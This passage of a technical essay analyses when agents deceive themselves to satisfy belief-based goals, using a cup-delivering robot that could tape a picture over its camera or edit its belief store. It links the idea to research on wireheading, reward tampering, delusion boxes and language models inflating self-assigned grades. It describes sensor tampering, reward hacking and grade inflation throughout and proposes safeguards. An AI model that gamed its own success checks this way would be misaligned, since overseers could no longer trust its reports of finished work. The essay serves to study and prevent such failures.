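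To beat 52.6 per cent, the robot has to raise P(g | π) by getting the cup onto the desk. A delivery that works with probability 0.8 raises the limit to 0.8 / 0.95 = 84 per cent. So even a robot that seeks only a belief has a reason to carry the cup, as long as it updates its beliefs correctly.

### A picture in front of the camera

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.1 that a cup is on the desk. It can either deliver a cup, which makes g true with probability 0.8, or tape a picture of a cup on a desk in front of its camera, which leaves the probability of g at 0.1. Under either plan, it then takes two photographs and updates its belief.

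Suppose also that the belief update uses a fixed sensor model in which the camera reports a cup 90 per cent of the time when one is there and 3 per cent of the time when none is, and errors are independent. Each report of a cup therefore multiplies the odds by 30. The initial odds are 1 to 9, so two reports raise them to 900 to 9, or 100 to 1, a belief of 0.99.

The model is accurate when the lens is clear. With the picture taped up, the camera reports a cup both times regardless of what is on the desk, so the reports provide no evidence and the correct belief is still 0.1. But the update doesn't account for the picture, so the robot stores 0.99.

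| What the planner ranks plans by | Deliver the cup | Tape up the picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted stored belief, on average | 0.80 | 0.99 | Picture |
| Predicted world state | 0.80 | 0.10 | Delivery |
| Belief updated with knowledge of the picture, on average | 0.80 | 0.10 | Delivery |

The last two rows agree because the average belief in g after correct updating equals the probability of g. This holds for any plan, so a planner that updates correctly makes the same choice whether it ranks plans by its average belief in g or by the probability that g is true.

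A planner that ranks plans by their chance of storing at least 0.95 prefers the picture even more strongly. After a delivery, the stored belief passes 0.95 only if both photographs show a cup, which happens with probability

0.80 × 0.9² + 0.20 × 0.03² = 0.65.

With the picture in place, the robot is certain to pass. A robot that updated its beliefs correctly would have at most a 0.1 / 0.95 chance of passing, or about 11 per cent.

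The picture works because the robot uses two models that disagree. The planner's model P predicts the camera's reports and includes the effect of the picture. The update's model Q turns those reports into a stored belief and leaves the picture out. If o stands for the reports, the planner predicts an average stored belief of

Σₒ P(o | π) × Q(g | o).

This must equal P(g | π) if Q(g | o) equals P(g | o, π). In a robot that uses a single model for both jobs, the two are equal by construction, even if the model is wrong. Suppose this model has no information about pictures. The robot then predicts that its camera will probably show an empty desk after it tapes up a picture, and expects an average belief of 0.1. It therefore has no motive to deceive itself this way, though the camera could still mislead it if it taped up the picture for some other reason.

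### The conditions for self-deception

Three conditions must all hold for a planner to deceive itself on purpose:

1. It ranks plans by the content of its future belief store.
2. It foresees how the update will change that store.
3. The update will not take the interfering action into account.

Without the first condition, the robot may correctly predict that the picture will raise its stored belief to 0.99 and still deliver the cup, because it scores the picture at 0.1. Without the second, it doesn't predict that the picture will raise its belief. Without the third, the picture leaves its belief at 0.1.

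The third condition can hold because the sensor model is fixed, as in the example. It can also hold because the robot erases its memory of taping up the picture, or because it writes the belief directly into its belief store without using the camera.

Even when all three conditions hold, the planner will deceive itself only if a trick is available and produces a higher average stored belief than doing the task. If the delivery succeeded 995 times in 1,000, its average stored belief would be 0.995, higher than the picture's 0.99, and the planner would carry the cup. A designer who tested only this robot could easily miss the faulty criterion, which would show up once the gripper wore out or somebody printed a more convincing picture.

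The planner's prediction can also be wrong. If the planner predicts that the belief update will ignore the picture, but the update takes it into account, the robot tapes up the picture and its belief stays at 0.1, so the attempt at self-deception fails.

### Expecting to believe something false

Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984, called Reflection, that ties a person's present beliefs to the beliefs they expect to have. Its form for exact probabilities is

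P(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x,

where P is the person's probability now and Pₜ the probability at a later time t. On the supposition that you will later give A a probability of 0.7, you should give it 0.7 now. If you average over every value you might come to hold, your present probability equals your expected later one.

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen defends the Reflection principle with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news, even though, by his own procedures, any overnight data he could receive will bring the figure below 20 per cent by morning. His evening forecast is therefore a poor guide to his morning one, and he ought to revise his procedures. Van Fraassen also argues that anyone who changes opinions only by Bayes' rule satisfies Reflection automatically.

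*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) cites Jonathan Weisberg's correction to this argument. The argument treats the opinions a person might actually reach as the ones they *think* they might reach. Someone who will follow Bayes' rule but doubts that they will can violate the principle. Similarly, a planner's choice depends on the update it predicts, whether or not that prediction is right.

The best-known counterexamples involve people who expect to lose their judgement. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to make him think that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness. Briggs discusses David Christensen's imaginary drug LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, you shouldn't conclude now that you can fly. The robot is in this position as it reaches for the tape, since its degree of belief is 0.1 and it foresees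 that this will rise to 0.99. It doesn't have to hold both beliefs at once, which is the requirement that makes self-deception sound paradoxical.

One of van Fraassen's two replies to such cases concerns a scientist who learns that a poor diet will incline him towards materialism. The scientist should answer that, being "forewarned", he will change his mind only for good reasons. Van Fraassen compares this to people who predict rain when their chilblains hurt and who, as their condition gets worse, wait for more pain before doing so. A robot that allows for the picture when it reads its camera makes the same kind of correction.

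The other reply covers people who can't make the correction. If the diet also destroyed the scientist's ability to weigh his inclinations, van Fraassen would no longer count what he said as his opinion, and the principle would not apply. By this standard, the 0.99 that a fixed sensor model produces may not be an opinion. That may preserve the claim that a rational agent can't plan to deceive itself, but it doesn't help the owner, because the planner ranks plans by the stored number whether or not that number counts as a belief.

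Briggs keeps the principle but restricts it. In her version, a person has to follow Reflection if she is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. Which requirement the picture violates depends on how the robot records what it sees. A belief-space planner records that the camera reported a cup, which is true, and then draws the wrong conclusion from it. A BDI agent typically records the percept on(cup,desk), so its evidence is false.

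For everyone else, Briggs gives a formula that follows from the probability axioms:

P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Dᵣ is the amount by which the person expects a later belief of r to exceed what the evidence will support. For the picture, r is 0.99 and the evidence supports 0.10, so Dᵣ is 0.89. The robot's stored belief also rises by this amount without the robot doing anything for the cup. If the camera is only slightly overconfident, Dᵣ is small, and a planner with the wrong criterion has only a small incentive to exploit that overconfidence.

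### Erasing the evidence

The identity assumes that the robot keeps its whole record, so deleting part of the record can change the average. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5, then takes a photograph of what looks like an empty desk and lowers its belief to 0.1. It can return to 0.5 by deleting the photograph and restoring its old belief.

Forgetting can also lower a belief. Briggs retells William Talbott's example of a man who is eating spaghetti and knows that he will forget this dinner. Later he will remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten, so he expects his belief that he ate spaghetti tonight to fall to 0.10, though he is now sure of it. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) adds a separate backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes of belief.

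Deleting the photograph doesn't help a robot that remembers its own habits. If it knows that it deletes every photograph of an empty desk, a missing photograph is as informative as Ann's silence. Deleting the photograph helps only if the robot also forgets the habit or updates its beliefs without taking the habit into account.

Remembering the habit also makes good evidence less convincing. In a story by Frank Arntzenius that Briggs also discusses, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by sea, they replace his memories with memories of the mountains. A traveller who crossed the mountains keeps his true memories, but he knows he would have the same ones if he had come by sea, so he gives the mountain route a probability of only one half.

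The same thing can happen to a robot that erases its memory of taping up the picture. Suppose its update now allows for a picture on the lens, and the camera has reported a cup twice. If the robot gives a taped-up picture a probability of 1 in 1,000, its belief that there is a cup on the desk ends up at 0.98. If it knows that it tapes one up half the time, that belief ends up at only 0.17, even in the runs where the lens is clear and there is a cup on the desk.

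Further observation with an untampered sensor also tends to undo the gain from forgetting. *Information Validates the Prior* proves a theorem about two people, Anne and Bob, who start from different probabilities. Under certain conditions, Anne expects better evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer to her current one. Here, Anne corresponds to the robot before it deletes the photograph, with a belief of 0.1, and Bob to the robot afterwards, with a belief of 0.5. If the later robot takes one new photograph with the camera described above and a clear lens, the earlier robot expects the later robot's belief to fall from 0.5 to 0.20. A robot that erased evidence to raise its average belief would therefore also have a reason to avoid new observations.

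### Which agents would do it

| Agent | Ranks plans by future beliefs | Foresees the update | Update ignores the interference | Deceives itself on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent with a fixed plan library | No | No | Often | No |
| BDI agent that plans over its own mental notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a note is the best-ranked plan |
| Belief-space planner with one model for prediction and updating | Yes | Yes, if the model is right | No | No |
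| Belief-space planner whose update has a separate, fixed sensor model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a trick is the best-ranked plan |

A BDI agent with a fixed plan library doesn't compare plans by the beliefs they would lead to. Even if its selection function favours plans that have often closed their goals, it relies on past results instead of the predictions a planner would make.

A belief base also lacks the balance that Bayes' rule provides. If Ann reports a cup, the agent adds on(cup,desk), but if she sends nothing, the agent usually leaves its beliefs unchanged. Salow calls an inquiry "no-lose" if it can produce evidence for a claim but never against it. He argues that a well-informed inquirer can't set one up, but an AgentSpeak programmer can do so by accident. An agent that asks ten colleagues whether there is a cup on the desk is more likely to end up believing there is one than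 an agent that asks only one colleague, even if the desk is empty and each colleague only occasionally makes an honest mistake.

A BDI agent might have a planner that can combine any steps found in its plan bodies, including the mental note `+on(cup,desk)`, and that tests the goal against the agent's predicted belief base. Fetching the cup takes four actions, while the note takes one step and always works, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose the note. CANPLAN2's look-ahead is less likely to make this mistake because it works through the programmer's plans instead of combining single steps freely, but it could still pick a plan that adds a mental note too early.

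The programmer can prevent this by keeping the cup and the belief about the cup separate in the planner's descriptions. The note then has the effect "the agent believes on(cup,desk)", the delivery has the effect on(cup,desk), and the planner's goal is on(cup,desk).

A belief-space planner, such as the one by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, can easily meet the first two conditions, so whether it would deceive itself depends on how it updates its beliefs. If the POMDP's world state includes whether a picture is taped to the lens, the update discounts the camera's reports for as long as the picture stays there. If the state leaves this out, the update could still discount a report that comes right after the taping, because it accounts for the last action, but it would trust the next photograph as if the lens were clear.

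Planners that simplify their predictions can also temporarily violate the identity. Zhao and colleagues' system, BKLVA, plans optimistically, so a robot using it might plan to look at the desk and find a cup even though it has no reason to expect one there. The robot then looks through a working camera, so it isn't deceiving itself.

BKLVA might also accept a taped-up photograph, but its planner has no description of an action that would fool GPT-4o, so it does not meet the second condition. A planner that learned from experience which pictures produce which answers could meet that condition without anyone intending it.

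### Checking the average before acting

The identity suggests a safeguard, since a plan that exploits the update often makes the predicted stored belief differ from the predicted state of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies a closely related test to an agent that has to learn what its designers value. The agent treats its reward signal as evidence about their utility function, the scale on which they rank outcomes. Like the cup robot, it predicts the effect of interfering with its sensor but learns as if the signal were genuine.

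Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent that assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being bad and 1/3 to losing being good. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report the highest reward. Those reports would make it certain that losing was good, so it ranks this plan above one with a neutral result. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow the agent to take only actions whose predicted rewards match what its learning model expects. They prove that its average later belief about the utility function then equals its present one, which removes the incentive to deceive itself. They compare the forbidden actions to looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

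Their test has to be changed for the cup example. The agent's actions shouldn't affect what its designers value, so its average belief about their values should stay the same. But delivering a cup should change the robot's belief about the desk. For an achievement goal, the planner should instead compare the average stored belief with P(g | π). The delivery passes because both are 0.80, while the picture fails because the average stored belief is 0.99 and P(g | π) is 0.10.

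An agent can manipulate a learning process even if its choice of actions can't change what it will learn on average. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls such a process "unriggable" and shows how an agent can still manipulate it. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. The probability of a reward for white winning is still one half, so the average is unchanged, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

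The robot could do something similar by swapping the labels "cup" and "no cup" in its image software. If it starts at 0.5 and its camera is otherwise perfect, it stores 1 when the desk is empty and 0 when the cup is there. The average stored belief is 0.5, which equals P(g), but every stored belief is wrong. A stricter test follows the form of van Fraassen's principle. Among the runs the planner predicts will end with a stored belief of x, the cup must be on the desk in a fraction x of them. The swapped labels fail this test because the desk is empty in every run that ends with a belief of 1.

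A planner that can run either test has already calculated P(g | π), so it could rank plans by that. Everitt and Hutter reject the equivalent shortcut for their agent, because an agent that acted on its current guess about the utility function would have a reason to avoid learning a better one. A robot whose fixed goal is to put a cup on the desk doesn't have this problem. Its owner can still require a stored belief of 0.95 that the cup is there before the robot stops, as long as the robot ranks the plans that meet this requirement by their probability of putting the cup there.

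## How does this compare with wireheading and reward tampering?

Research on wireheading began with a different kind of agent, the reinforcement-learning (RL) agent. After each action, an RL agent receives an observation and a number called the reward, and it searches for the way of acting that collects the most reward over time. The designer has to set the rewards so that the agent collects the most by doing its job.

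Suppose a designer gives the cup robot a reward of 1 whenever its image software reports a cup on the desk. The robot ranks actions by the reward it expects, so it now uses the report to choose actions as well as to test for success. Taping a picture of a cup over the camera brings the same reward as delivering a cup, so a robot that discovers this has a reason to do it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, trace the word "wireheading" to 1954 experiments in which researchers put an electrode into a rodent's brain to stimulate "reward" directly.

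### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this opportunity as a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent gives the box a program d, and when the world sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o) instead. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would reprogram the box.

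| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early arrival of the observations that count as success | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
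| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it rules out | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent is closest to the cup robot. The agent's goal depends only on its observations, so a convincing image of a cup on the desk counts as success. Each step before success halves its value. Suppose actually delivering the cup takes five steps and the box can produce the image in one. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, using it is worth at least P × 2⁻¹, while delivering the cup is worth at most 2⁻⁵. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁴, or 1 in 16.

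The RL agent can fake only its reward and still see everything else, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box because it can't learn which environment it is in from fabricated observations. Similarly, a robot rewarded for being certain of the desk's initial state gains nothing by sweeping the desk.

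Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, but that doesn't help an owner who wants a cup delivered. Their goal-seeking agent fails partly because they defined its success as a function of observations. A BDI agent or belief-space planner can have a goal about the cup itself, although it still has to judge success from what it has observed.

### Utility computed from a learned model

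In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes to give the agent a goal about the world by computing utility in two steps. He starts from his concern for his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He judged from his mental model that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A film of happy dogs would not have satisfied him, because he would have known it was a film.

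First, the agent infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. If u_q is 1 when the cup is on the desk and 0 otherwise, u(h) is simply the robot's probability that the cup is there. This is the same kind of weighted sum as a POMDP planner's reward for a belief state.

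The designer has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model. The function therefore contains a specification, such as "the cup is on the desk", that the software must later match to something in the model.

Hibbard shows how this works with a small example. The environment has three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them takes the wrong value once in a hundred steps. The agent can see two of the variables and earns utility by matching the third. It can also replace what it sees with values it chooses, but it would then miss the next irregularity and guess less accurately from then on, so it leaves its inputs alone. In a second example, an agent that keeps observing earns an average of 0.875 per step, compared with 0.5 for one that blinds itself.

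Hibbard infers that agents with model-based utility avoid deluding themselves because they need accurate estimates. That need explains his examples, where the agent earns utility by guessing correctly, but only partly explains the cup robot. Looking at the desk raises the robot's expected utility only if the robot can act on what it sees. Once it can do nothing more about the cup, it has no reason to keep the lens clear or to cover it. Hibbard mentions a similar exception, in which an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe anything.

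A badly specified utility function can still give an agent a reason to tamper with its signals, even if it is defined over states of the world. Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as where the cup is, and a part that describes what the agent has done to its own signals. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing by deluding itself. But utility can also depend on the other part. Whether the camera reports a cup is a fact about the world too, and a robot with that goal would tape up a picture of a cup in front of the camera even though it knew the desk was empty.

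Learning the specification from examples doesn't remove the problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent working out its goal from the rewards people send may conclude that the goal is the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this. A robot that learned the meaning of "cup on the desk" only from labelled camera pictures would face a similar ambiguity, because the camera shows a cup in every example where one is on the desk.

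Model-based utility also needs an accurate model. Hibbard accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short defence of the idea, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. Hibbard is right that this isn't wireheading, since the person has no motive to be wrong. The same is true of a robot that mistakes a pen-holder for a cup.

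### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

An RL system can go wrong in the program that computes the reward or in the information the program receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. Reward-function tampering changes the program, its output or the feedback that trains it, while input tampering makes the program's information misleading. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

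They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can influence what. For the cup robot, two of the paths would be:

```
action -> cup's location    -> camera image -> reward
action -> state of the lens -> camera image -> reward
```

The designer wants the robot to use the first path, but the second allows input tampering. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. The diagrams can therefore rule out an incentive, but they can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

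In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees there. It can also visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, which they compare to taping a picture to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

A camera with a picture in front of it still works normally, but the relationship between its image and the thing the designer cares about has changed. Everitt and colleagues count something as input tampering only if it takes this relationship outside the range the designer intended. Turning the camera away from the desk also changes the image, but a designer would normally expect that.

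The incentive is weaker if the agent needs the same images to find its way around. A robot that covers its only camera may be unable to do anything else. If the reward came from a separate camera above the desk, the robot could cover that one and still see where it was going.

The remedy for reward-function tampering is for the agent to judge predicted futures by its current reward function. If the robot considers redefining "on the desk" as "in the kitchen", it predicts that the cup would stay in the kitchen. Its current function doesn't reward that, so it gains nothing from the change. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar result for agents that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, which evaluate outcomes with their own utility function. An RL agent works against repeated attempts to stop it wireheading, but with Dewey's agents "the problem vanishes".

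An agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function may try to stop its owner from correcting that function if it expects its later actions to follow whatever function it has by then. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent lacks this incentive if it plans as if the current function will always guide its actions, provided that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and rewards only states of the world. Neither way of planning prevents input tampering by itself, because a function that depends only on the latest image still rewards a picture of a cup.

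### Rewards computed from beliefs

A reward function can guard against input tampering by using the agent's whole history of actions and observations. It could then withhold reward from a robot that had taped something over its lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, since the function can reward only that way of acting. But a designer who knew exactly how the robot should act could usually program it to do so.

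Hibbard's proposal suggests computing the reward directly from the agent's belief state, so that observations affect the reward only through what the agent infers from them. In favour of this, Everitt and colleagues argue that a suitably designed agent has no incentive to change the predictive model that produces its beliefs. This requires that the agent plan as if it will keep its present model, that its reward function stay fixed, and that the model affect the world only through the agent's actions.

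This agrees with the result that a planner gains nothing by taping up a picture if it uses the same model to predict observations and to update its beliefs.

The reward function also has to read the belief correctly. Suppose the robot stores its belief as two numbers, where (0.9, 0.1) means a 0.9 probability that the cup is on the desk. After further training, a new version of the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would reward the robot for keeping the cup off the desk. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to keep its model from changing, even when the change would improve its predictions. If the reward function misreads some beliefs from the start, the agent may be able to earn reward by seeking out those beliefs.

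Beliefs can also lack the information the reward needs. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the cup only if some future observation might reveal where the cup is. In the diamond example, the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes later, so the real positions still matter for its predictions. A robot with a picture permanently fixed over its only camera could predict every image without tracking the desk. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the best reward functions may use both the belief and the full history.

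Majha and colleagues are less sure that beliefs remove the incentive, and they leave the question open. They imagine a cleaning robot that updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule and receives more reward the tidier it believes the room to be. A robot that updates this way seemingly can't choose what to believe, but it might edit the memory where it stores its beliefs.

Bayes' rule protects only beliefs that come from the update, and an edit to memory bypasses the update. The robot therefore has a reason to make the edit if it ranks plans by the number it will find in memory, but not if it ranks them by how tidy it predicts the room will be. In the equations of Everitt and colleagues, the predictive model produces each new belief, so they don't represent such an edit separately.

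### Matching the parts

Majha and colleagues identify six places where an agent could interfere: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that turns the state of the world into an observation, the stored belief, and the routine that updates beliefs. Their diagrams show an incentive to alter observations only if the reward depends on them. When the reward depends on beliefs, the agent also has an incentive to alter the stored belief and the update routine.

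Each of these has a counterpart in a BDI agent or a planner:

| Part of the cup robot | Example of interference | Number in the six-part list | Type of reward tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A picture covers the lens | 3 or 4 | Input |
| Belief update | The update treats every image as a cup | 6 | Change to the predictive model |
| Belief base | The robot writes on(cup,desk) directly | 5 | No separate type |
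| Goal test | A new rule counts a cup in the kitchen as on the desk | 2 | Reward function |
| Result of the test | The robot records the goal as achieved without testing it | 1 | Reward function |

The delusion box belongs in the first row because it changes the input before the agent's sensors receive it. Majha and colleagues also ran simulations in grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares, with a tile that altered one part of the agent. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile. The simulations covered the first four places but neither of the two that concern beliefs.

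The comparison holds better for the parts than for the incentives. A BDI robot with a fixed plan library has every part listed in the table, and any of them can contribute to a false success. But the robot doesn't predict which plan would make the test succeed, so it has no incentive to cause the error. A causal influence diagram of this robot would contain no reward node that a path could lead to.

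Majha and colleagues' formal definition of wireheading does not make this distinction. It counts an agent as wireheading if it acts directly on anything in their diagrams besides the state of the world, including its own beliefs. But an AgentSpeak plan can write a mental note, and every basic action in GOAL updates the agent's beliefs. Under this definition, a robot without a camera is wireheading when it records where it has just put the cup. Majha and colleagues admit that the definition may cover some desirable behaviour, though their example is an agent that corrects a designer's mistake.

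Everitt and colleagues' definitions avoid this result because they depend on what the designer intended. A mental note that the designer put into the plan library isn't tampering. But this also means that nobody can identify tampering in a program without knowing what its designer meant each part to do.

The forum post *clarifying wireheading terminology* attributes some failures called wireheading to a reward function that relies on incomplete observations of the world, and others to the agent being part of the world it acts on. A robot fooled by a pen-holder is an example of the first kind. Editing the belief base is an example of the second, since it is possible only because the robot can change its own memory.

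### What the older work anticipated

It would be easy to conclude that BDI and planning researchers had described wireheading decades earlier, but they had described only parts of it.

In 1991, Rao and Georgeff used a separate axiom of true beliefs to connect an agent's belief that it has achieved its goal with actually achieving it. A tampering agent would exploit the gap between the two. However, Rao and Georgeff treated false beliefs as a lack of competence and didn't consider an agent with a reason to acquire them.

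Golden came closer in 1998 with the planner that might move a file to "find" it, a shortcut it could discover by combining actions. But the shortcut changes the fact the user asked about, while the sensors and the knowledge base still work as intended. Neither his examples nor his labels cover an agent that alters its own sensors.

Kaelbling's 1998 work on POMDPs comes closest to belief-based reward. Kaelbling argues there that rewarding a belief is harmless when the belief comes from a correct model. A POMDP can already represent an agent covering its camera, because the probability of an observation depends on the action as well as the resulting state. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) defines wireheading in these terms, as choosing an action that changes the observation other than by changing the state. Kaelbling's argument covers such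 an action if the model includes it, but doesn't cover a planner that predicts the action's effect and leaves that effect out of its belief update.

The later papers show little sign of drawing on this work. Everitt and colleagues cite the 1998 POMDP paper for its definition of partial observation and its belief states, but nothing by Cohen and Levesque, Rao or Golden. Hibbard, Ring and Orseau, and Majha and colleagues cite no BDI research either. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. Hibbard does acknowledge that designers commonly defined utility over models they had programmed in advance, and he claims novelty only for agents that learn their models.

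The older work had therefore already recognized that an agent can falsely believe its goal holds, and that it can pass a test for knowledge by changing the fact it was meant to find out. The works discussed here did not address when an agent would have a reason to corrupt its own measurements.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

Developers increasingly train language models using the models' judgements of their own answers. If those judgements set the reward, the model controls both its answers and their scores.

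Africa and Ting tested this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

| Condition | What the model produces | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An external score |
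| Honest | An answer and a grade for it | An external score |
| Selfgrade | An answer and a grade for it | The model's own grade |

The effect was largest for summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grades exceeded the external scores by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Both conditions used the same grading prompt, so the difference of 0.37 is a better measure of the effect of rewarding the grade than 0.92. For film reviews, grades were too high by about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and showed almost no inflation in the Honest condition.

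The external score for summaries, ROUGE, measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. Some of the apparent overconfidence in the Honest condition may come from comparing two scales that measure different things.

Africa and Ting also prove that an optimal agent always manipulates if a manipulating action always earns the maximum reward of 1 and every honest action earns at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that takes one honest action first loses at least 1 − r in reward, even if it manipulates at every later step.

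This explains the high grades but not the poor answers. A self-grading model can write a good answer and still give itself a 1, so its reward doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. Mistral, for example, inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but in the Selfgrade condition a correct answer brought no reward by itself.

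The experiment also doesn't show that the models deceived themselves, because a model could write "1" as its grade whatever it had internally computed about the answer. The models didn't need to foresee that high grades would earn more reward, since training strengthened whatever had earned more. Similarly, a BDI agent that chose plans by how often they had closed their goals would come to favour a plan that adds its own closing belief. Such behaviour can therefore arise without meeting the conditions for deliberate self-deception, which include foresight. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly.

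Longer training can expose a weakness that doesn't show up in a short run. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions, and in one set-up the model was its own evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, then levelled off. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Including known correct answers in 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early also prevented it, but didn't remove the weakness.

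A model can also reward itself for consistency. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses a method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. It proves that this training pushes the model towards always giving the answer it was most likely to give at the start. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30 per cent of the time. Over many samples, the wrong answer usually wins the vote, and each win makes the model more likely to give it again. Agreement between the samples is weak evidence because they can share an error, as two pictures taken under the same glare can.

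In Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agent could reset an internal measure of its own satisfaction. These were small RL agents in simulated rooms, where they had to find a key and get through a locked door. Each agent had three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open a door. The reward for satisfaction at each step was the fall in the agent's total drive D, which is the sum of the squares of the three need levels. Over T steps, the intermediate values cancel:

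(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ D₀.

Each need started at 0.5, so D₀ was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, which was the most an agent could earn by resetting its needs. Finishing the task brought a separate reward. In all 200 room layouts that Metoyer checked for the first task, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and finishing the task. The best policy would therefore combine a little tampering with finishing the task.

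The trained agents did much worse:

| Task | Runs solved without the reset action | Runs solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Key, door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random overall, and they hadn't become fixated on the reset. In the first task, they used it in 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14 per cent for an agent acting at random. Metoyer concludes that the learning algorithm failed to learn the task, even though finishing it brought more reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar obstacle in language-model agents, which settled on strategies that earned reward early and never discovered the safe one.

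Metoyer classifies the reset as input tampering because it changes the need levels that the reward function reads, but not the function itself. The nearest equivalent in the cup robot is writing to the belief base. The results come from one learning algorithm in two simple tasks, and Metoyer calculated the returns in the sampled layouts only after the experiments. They still show that an analysis of incentives can fail to predict what training produces, since nearly all the agents that could reset their needs did not finish the task, even though the best policy did.

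A small penalty for each reset changed this. In one setting of the first task, agents solved 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low.
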